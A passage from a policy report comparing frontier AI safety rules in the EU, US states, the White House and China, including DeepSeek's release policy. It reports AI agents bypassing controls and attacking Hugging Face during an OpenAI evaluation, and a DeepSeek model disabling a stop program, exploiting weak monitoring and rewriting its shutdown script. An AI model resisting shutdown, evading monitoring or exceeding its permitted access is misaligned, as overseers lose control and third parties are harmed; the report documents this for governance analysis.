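Google DeepMind made a similar change to its main framework in September 2025, about two months after the code came out, when it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Google had recently agreed to sign the code, so the code may have prompted the change. But its researchers had already been studying manipulation, and the company might have added the threshold anyway. If the code was the cause, this is a good example of de facto diffusion, because the framework isn't limited to models sold in Europe.

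A developer tests each model only once, so if it tests for manipulation to satisfy the AI Office, customers in Brazil benefit too. Information about the model spreads much less easily, because developers send full model reports and incident reports to the AI Office, and a regulator in Brazil has no right to see them.

Signing the code doesn't seem to separate careful companies from careless ones. The three highest scorers in the AI Safety Index had all signed, but Meta, which didn't sign, scored higher than two signatories, Mistral and xAI. The three leaders already had safety frameworks, so they may have found the code easier to sign. The index appeared before enforcement began, so it can't show what the threat of fines has changed.

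The evidence that the code has had an effect is therefore strongest for changes to documents and for one category of risk. It is much weaker for the frameworks and capability tests, which several companies already had. The code may still keep companies from abandoning these practices when competition becomes fiercer. That would be valuable but hard to observe, since the effect would consist of cuts that companies chose not to make.

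### Whether the Brussels effect extends to AI

Others besides Siegmann and Anderljung expected European AI rules to spread. The code's drafting chairs called it "a starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might indicate which norms would shape expectations worldwide.

Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect give some support to the idea that the code changes how developers act outside the EU. The EU is a large market, the Commission now has real powers, and developers pay much of the cost of testing only once per model. But companies wrote many of the code's practices first. If a developer in California follows a Californian practice that Brussels later adopted, European market power is hardly the reason. The Brussels effect better explains the parts of the code that companies lacked or had dropped, such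 as OpenAI's work on manipulation.

Critics, including Almada, have questioned how far the Act will spread and whether that would be desirable. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the Act relies heavily on product-safety law, which is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. If other countries copied that approach, it could weaken the EU's wider effort to promote those rights. This objection is weaker for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where product-safety methods such as testing and incident reports work fairly well.

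In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) doubted that the EU could set a fixed global standard for a technology changing so quickly. He saw more promise in jurisdictions trying different rules and learning from the results. The code partly fits this approach because it refers to the current state of the art instead of prescribing particular tests. Other governments could adopt its method of supervision even if they rejected the AI Act.

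Foreign legislation so far supports a limited version of the Brussels effect. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has special duties for high-impact uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, much as the AI Act does. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar risk categories in December 2024. Japan passed a law without fines in 2025, and a Canadian bill lapsed in January of that year. Similar categories also don't prove that a government or company copied the EU. DeepSeek uses comparable risk categories but has not signed the code.

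The EU is seeking a global agreement on AI rather than relying on its market to spread the code. Uuk cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that the EU was renewing this effort after failing to win over President Trump. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents like the Hugging Face attack often crossed borders. The EU would have less need for such an agreement if trade were already making the code the world's standard.

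### The delay for high-risk uses

The EU has also postponed a large part of its AI Act. The Act has separate rules for uses it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives software for scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit as examples. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved them to 2027 and 2028, and the member states' governments gave their final approval on 29 June, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026).

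The postponement did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission began to enforce on time. The same amendments also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The delay was therefore not a general retreat from the Act, nor is it evidence that the EU had loosened its rules on severe risks.

The postponement shows that the EU responds to worries about competition. Forty large businesses had signed a "Stop the Clock" petition asking for a pause, and Kaplan cited it when Meta refused to sign the code. Bradford describes companies that adjust to European rules and then lobby other governments to adopt them, but here companies lobbied the EU to postpone the rules before they had to adjust. A government considering a similar law may now wait to see whether Europe keeps to the new dates.

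Because of the delay, companies have not yet had to comply in Europe with most of the rules covered by Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of a Brussels effect for AI. A lack of worldwide compliance today is therefore not evidence against the forecast. For hiring software, the forecast can first be tested after December 2027.

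## American state laws and the White House commitment of 2026

The United States has no federal law on severe risks from AI, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed one since 2025. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The White House opposes such state laws, and in September 2026 it obtained a new voluntary commitment from six companies.

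### From framework to legal duty in California

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on suppliers of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and proposals by the think tank CSIS. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators then put more weight on transparency and less on liability. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

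AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the Act. The legislature reasoned that developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

The Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each release.

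The Act is concerned with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
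- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its risk thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights, use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what to write about each one. The Act does not set a capability threshold, prescribe a test, or specify a point at which a company must stop training or selling a model.

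But under SB 53, the company must then follow the framework it has written. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can still change the framework, or withdraw a promise in it, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

The Act also gives companies a reason to promise less, because "we may consider pausing" is a much harder commitment to break than "we will pause training." Stelling and colleagues found similarly vague phrases in frameworks written before the Act became law, so the Act didn't cause them, but it does make them more useful to a company's lawyers.

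When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

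Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report dangers and breaches of the Act to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not retaliate.

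Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the bill.

For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act. California's penalties could add up over several violations, but a single penalty would probably cost a leading developer less than delaying a major release.

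### Copies in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later replaced it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's main definitions and its ten framework topics almost word for word and in the same order. It also contains the same passage about what developers had voluntarily established.

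Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the legislature largely modelled it on the other two laws. The table draws on the statutes and, for Illinois, on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
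| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework | Ten topics | Same ten | Same ten |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
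| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Main authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result part of an emerging patchwork, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls it a de facto national standard. The second description is much more accurate for frameworks and release reports, because a company can write one document for all three states. However, Davis Wright Tremaine overstates one difference by presenting Illinois's anonymous reporting channel for employees as an improvement on California's. The California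 Act requires the same channel, with the same monthly and quarterly updates.

The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company that has to inform New York within 72 hours gains little from waiting longer to inform California. Whistleblower protection is easier to split by state, because it depends on where an employee works. The RAISE Act gives employees in New York no such protection, though other laws may.

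The Illinois audit is the largest difference. Its effects will reach well beyond the state, because the developer practices an auditor checks for Illinois also affect users in Texas or Kenya. According to CSIS, California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Large developers that operate in both states will still have to undergo an audit from 2028 under the Illinois law.

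The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed version of the bill, which predates the signed law. Under that text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

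These rules address some of the conflicts of interest found in factory audits. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which includes following its own framework, and doesn't have to judge whether that framework is strict enough. ISO 14001 audits have the same limitation.

### Why the states chose the same model

Companies helped this model spread. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic had proposed its own transparency framework for legislators to use.

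This fits the California effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks and a duty to publish one added little burden. They may also have preferred these laws to stricter ones. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

The approach also has support outside the companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

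CSIS also compared nine texts, including the EU's safety chapter and the Seoul commitments, and found that all of them contain measures on a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. But the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms, such as large-scale manipulation, than any current state law. Governments have therefore converged more on the procedure a developer should follow than on the dangers it should look for.

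### What companies published to comply

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company said it would use this document to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and would keep the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework.

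Both companies have separated what they promise regulators from what they promise voluntarily, but neither has written a separate safety policy for each jurisdiction. Their legal documents are meant to cover more than one law.

A developer's legal document can go further than its voluntary policy. Anthropic's legal document covered cyberattacks, for which its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold at the time. But Anthropic reserved its views on best practice for the voluntary policy, including those that go further than the law. The company may face no penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in that policy.

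SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition, so the attorney general could argue that Anthropic has to follow both the policy and the separate framework it published for compliance. Anthropic could reply that SB 53 requires it to follow only the compliance framework. The question appears to be untested.

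An early dispute over SB 53 was about what a company's own words meant. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI read the text as requiring them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance". If the attorney general took up a case like this, a court would have to interpret a sentence that the company wrote and can revise. A precise framework would be easier to enforce, but companies have little reason to write one.

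### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

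The suit relies on older laws, namely California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. The state wants a court order to end the alleged practices, restitution, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and any profits from the violations. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million.

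SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may help explain the choice. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines in terms of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face exposed five customer datasets, which is far below that scale.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents bypassed controls during a cybersecurity evaluation, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived the company and how much the risk increased.

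According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If most of these fell outside SB 53's definition, the law didn't require OpenAI to report them. OpenAI has said that it is isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring them more closely, and that the July attack didn't affect its customers' data.

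The state's claim that OpenAI misled the public also matters for voluntary promises. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) mentions an accusation of deceptive safety claims. If a court accepts this argument, California could act against misleading safety claims much as the FTC acts against misleading privacy policies. A company could avoid this risk by being more careful or saying less.

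### How California could check companies' claims

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, came out six days before the lawsuit. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims.

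Ziosi and colleagues say the outcome depends on choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They argue that California needs better ways to evaluate models, must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

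Under the Act, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but it cannot test a model or make a company hire an auditor. To verify what companies tell it, California has to rely on whistleblowers, the attorney general's investigations and any outside testing that companies choose to allow. Illinois's audits will fill part of this gap.

One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but some of them now have an interest in how California applies the law.

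### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their executives met President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that covers:

- controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
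- enough authority for oversight staff to stop models from hacking or gaining improper access to systems
- assessment by outside evaluators
- an independent board-level committee to review progress reports on the controls

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models", although the commitment calls for independent audits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitment a start.

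In substance, the pledge goes further than most of the state laws. It includes independent audits, which only Illinois requires, and a board committee, which none of the three states requires. The part about hacking also responds to the summer's incidents, many of which SB 53 may not cover. But the state laws require public frameworks and incident reports, and companies that break them can be penalized. Duball mentions no such duties in the pledge. The pledge is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, since he mentions no point at which a company must stop.

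Meta signed the White House commitment although it had refused to sign the EU's code. Both documents cover internal controls and outside evaluation, so Meta can't object to these measures in general. It may have objected more to the code's detail and its link to legal duties. Meta may also have found it harder to refuse the US president. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, are not on Duball's list.

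The pledge could still acquire some legal force. If a signatory falsely tells the public that it has carried out the promised controls, California could argue that it made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires frameworks to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A measure that six leading developers have endorsed may well qualify, although a company would still decide how to apply it.

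Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the pledge as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

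### Federal review before release

The federal government also reviews some models before release. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered making such reviews part of the release process. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a possible order that would let companies release models only "after they've been proven safe". The June executive order created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS.

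The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, then added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements let officials test a company's models directly instead of relying on the company's description of them. Neither the state laws nor the Joint Commitment, as Duball describes it, gives a government that access.

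The review framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare its tests with a company's own thresholds or know what happens when officials find a danger. California's law requires less testing but gives the public more information.

Companies also have to consider what the government might do if they refuse. The June order against Fable and Mythos showed that the government could restrict a model without a dedicated AI law. A developer may share a model early partly to avoid such an order after release. The federal approach is therefore less voluntary in practice than it is formally, at least for the most capable models.

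### Attempts to override state law

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The California Attorney General opposed it, arguing that states could respond more flexibly to a fast-changing technology. Congress dropped the ban in July. That month, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules.

An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further restrictions on funding. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law to override the states' rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to override it or the courts to strike it down.

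The first of two main arguments for a federal override is that companies can't comply with dozens of different laws at a reasonable cost. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, says that a federal law must override the states because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This argument is reasonable for the more than 1,000 state AI bills that critics have counted, which cover subjects from chatbots to hiring. It is much less convincing for the frontier laws, since New York and Illinois copied most of California's text.

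The second argument is that a few large states shouldn't decide policy for everyone. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He argued that companies would have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* likewise criticises New York for following California.

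This objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on the laws being different. People in Texas had no vote on the Illinois audit, though they do vote for Congress, which could replace the state laws with a national standard.

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) bases the objection on the Constitution, which limits how far states can burden trade across their borders. It argues that proposals like those in California and New York impose costs elsewhere that far outweigh the local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

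A challenge on these grounds would be difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. Except for the Illinois audit, the frontier laws' requirements also probably add only modest costs for companies that already had frameworks.

Opponents of an override say Congress could use the states' work. CSIS calls the states test beds and suggests that a federal law could build on what they learn. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, examined state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template. An override without a comparable federal standard would leave companies free to return to voluntary frameworks.

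The states have left room for a federal standard under certain conditions. California and New York can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, but companies would still have to publish a framework. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act if that standard also requires comparable independent audits. As Duball describes it, the Joint Commitment has no incident-reporting rules, so it wouldn't meet any of these conditions.

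In September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The November midterm elections changed the prospects somewhat. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but would need a bill that survives a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance to pass a light-touch federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe.

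## Chinese developers' safety policies

The Chinese government closely regulates the content of AI services, but most of its guidance on severe risks is voluntary. Many of the country's leading developers signed a joint safety pledge in December 2024 and then published little about how they carried it out. DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are used by companies around the world, published a safety framework on 3 December 2026. The framework closely resembles the EU's code of practice, which DeepSeek has not signed.

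### The industry pledge of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI safety commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese association of companies and research institutes. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release (partly through red-teaming), protect their data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and support safety research. The alliance later added commitments on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

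Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued a month later that Chinese and Western companies' promises were converging. This is true of the activities they promised, since the Seoul signatories had also agreed to test their models, make someone responsible for safety and be open about what they did. Many more Chinese companies joined the domestic pledge than the Seoul commitments, which only three have joined, not including DeepSeek.

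In Seoul, companies agreed to set risk thresholds, publish a framework by a fixed date and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. The Chinese pledge has no equivalent commitments, so a company could carry out all the tests it promised, find a serious danger and still release the model without breaking the pledge.

The Carnegie Endowment hoped that more Chinese firms would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and help build an international consensus among companies, but little of this has happened. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) still listed no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

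### What the state requires

China's binding rules apply mainly to services for the public. A company must register a generative AI service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A very capable model that only a few researchers use might therefore attract less attention from regulators than a weaker chatbot with millions of users. The EU and California, by contrast, base their strictest duties on the computing power used in training.

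Registration involves real testing. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as prohibited political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Few American or European frameworks set pass marks this precise. But a model that passed could still be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack.

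Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised several safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, and the institute mentions binding rules on labelling and incident reporting. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for closer monitoring of AI risks but set no capability threshold.

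The Chinese government's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that people could lose control of AI systems. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Companies can learn from the framework which dangers the government takes seriously, but they face no penalty for ignoring it.

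| Instrument | Status | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and standard for public AI services | Binding for registration | Prohibited content, discrimination, privacy |
| Labelling rules | Binding | Undisclosed AI-generated content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | A broad range, including weapons and loss of control |
| Industry alliance's pledge of 2024 | Voluntary | Testing, security and openness, without risk thresholds |

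China's AI policy has changed with the country's position in AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 gave China's leaders new confidence. They encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure and promised to create and improve AI laws. Faster deployment and stricter rules can conflict, and companies have to guess which the government will prioritize.

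### Tests by government-backed bodies

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, has run the most regular tests. CAICT's first safety evaluations were in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT works with the industry alliance to persuade companies to take part in the tests.

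ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in some Chinese models. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so customers can't tell which models to avoid, though companies can still learn about their own weaknesses. Anonymity may well persuade some companies to take part.

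*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a newer state-led benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Both problems matter to ordinary users, but neither is closely related to biological weapons or loss of control.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. When the Carnegie Endowment examined it in June 2025, its main function was to represent China in international discussions. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

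### How often developers publish safety results

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings:

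| Safety information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

In 22 of the 31 cases where a developer published a result, it did so after launch. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation of it in the journal *Nature* that September. A late result can still help researchers, but customers can't use it to make decisions on launch day.

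The figure of 3.6% may make Chinese developers look more careless than they are. Many of the 857 releases were minor models, and a developer has little reason to test whether a small model can help with weapons. The period also begins three years before the Seoul and Chinese pledges. Counting only each company's most capable models since 2025 would be a fairer test of whether it kept its promises. The summary has no equivalent figure for American developers.

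Companies may also have tested models without saying so. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had completed an undisclosed evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment. Chang and Hsiao also suggest that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about risks confidential. If so, a lack of published results is weaker evidence of a lack of testing in China than in California, where developers must publish summaries of their assessments.

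Still, some major releases seem to have had little safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it in December 2025, although the model came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had promised such testing a year earlier.

### What outside testers found

Outside tests give a better view of the models themselves. In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. But according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model could still turn off a program designed to stop it, exploit weak monitoring and, during long tasks, obey instructions meant to deceive it.

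ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) attributes similar findings to Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, but dates the evaluation about a month later. It reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% of tests with them. The higher figure applies to people who download the weights.

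The American government's testing body, CAISI, found mixed results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. However, it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. These findings call for some caution because CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. But the Chinese group, which does not share that interest, also found improvement alongside serious gaps.

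### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek's policy is a 12-page summary of what the company calls an internal framework. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Five months earlier, DeepSeek had received one of three failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Under the policy, a model that DeepSeek has approved for its website still needs separate approval before the company can publish the weights, because DeepSeek's filters protect only the hosted service.

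For each of the four risks, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
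| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | Analyse the model against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce the risks and obtain the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading controlled models | Show a sufficient, internally documented safety margin below the red lines, and obtain the committee's approval |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek determines a model's tier separately for each risk, not from an overall ranking. Suppose a new model is mediocre at most tasks but as good as the best American models at finding software vulnerabilities. It would be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks, whereas an average across all tasks could hide its strength in finding vulnerabilities. DeepSeek would have to meet the L3 conditions before publishing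 the weights.

The reasoning behind L1 is that a model weaker than one already available for download adds little danger. Under L1, a rival's release can therefore loosen the conditions for DeepSeek's next model.

DeepSeek may have difficulty making the upper comparison because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models since September 2025. It may have to rely partly on results that others publish. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy uses expert judgement instead of numerical limits. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree on whether a model has reached L3, and an outsider would have trouble showing that either was wrong.

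### Tests without safeguards

DeepSeek's risk management policy requires it to test, without its server filters, every model it plans to release as open weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) adds that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) lists separate evaluations of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

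Testing without filters is a sensible requirement, and going by Concordia AI's figures, it would have made a large difference. But it doesn't reproduce everything a downloader can do, such as training the model further to remove its refusals. OpenAI tried to simulate this before it released gpt-oss in 2025 by training versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. No published account of DeepSeek's policy mentions a similar test. Without one, DeepSeek could wrongly conclude that a model is unable to help with an attack when it is only refusing to.

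### The ethics committee

An ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve any open-weight release at L2 or L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. Members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

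Most or all of the people who decide whether to release a model may therefore work for the company that wants to release it. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result, though the committee could still approve a release despite a bad result.

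In future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, DeepSeek must confirm which risks it evaluated and explain why it published the model. But it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so the public will have the least information about its most important decisions.

### Comparison with the EU code and the Shanghai framework

The four risks in DeepSeek's policy are almost the same as those in the EU code. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy also refers to red lines in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The laboratory has tested models against earlier versions of that framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report on those tests. The table uses the risks covered in the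 laboratory's first round of tests, in 2025.

| EU code | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Chemical and biological risks |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
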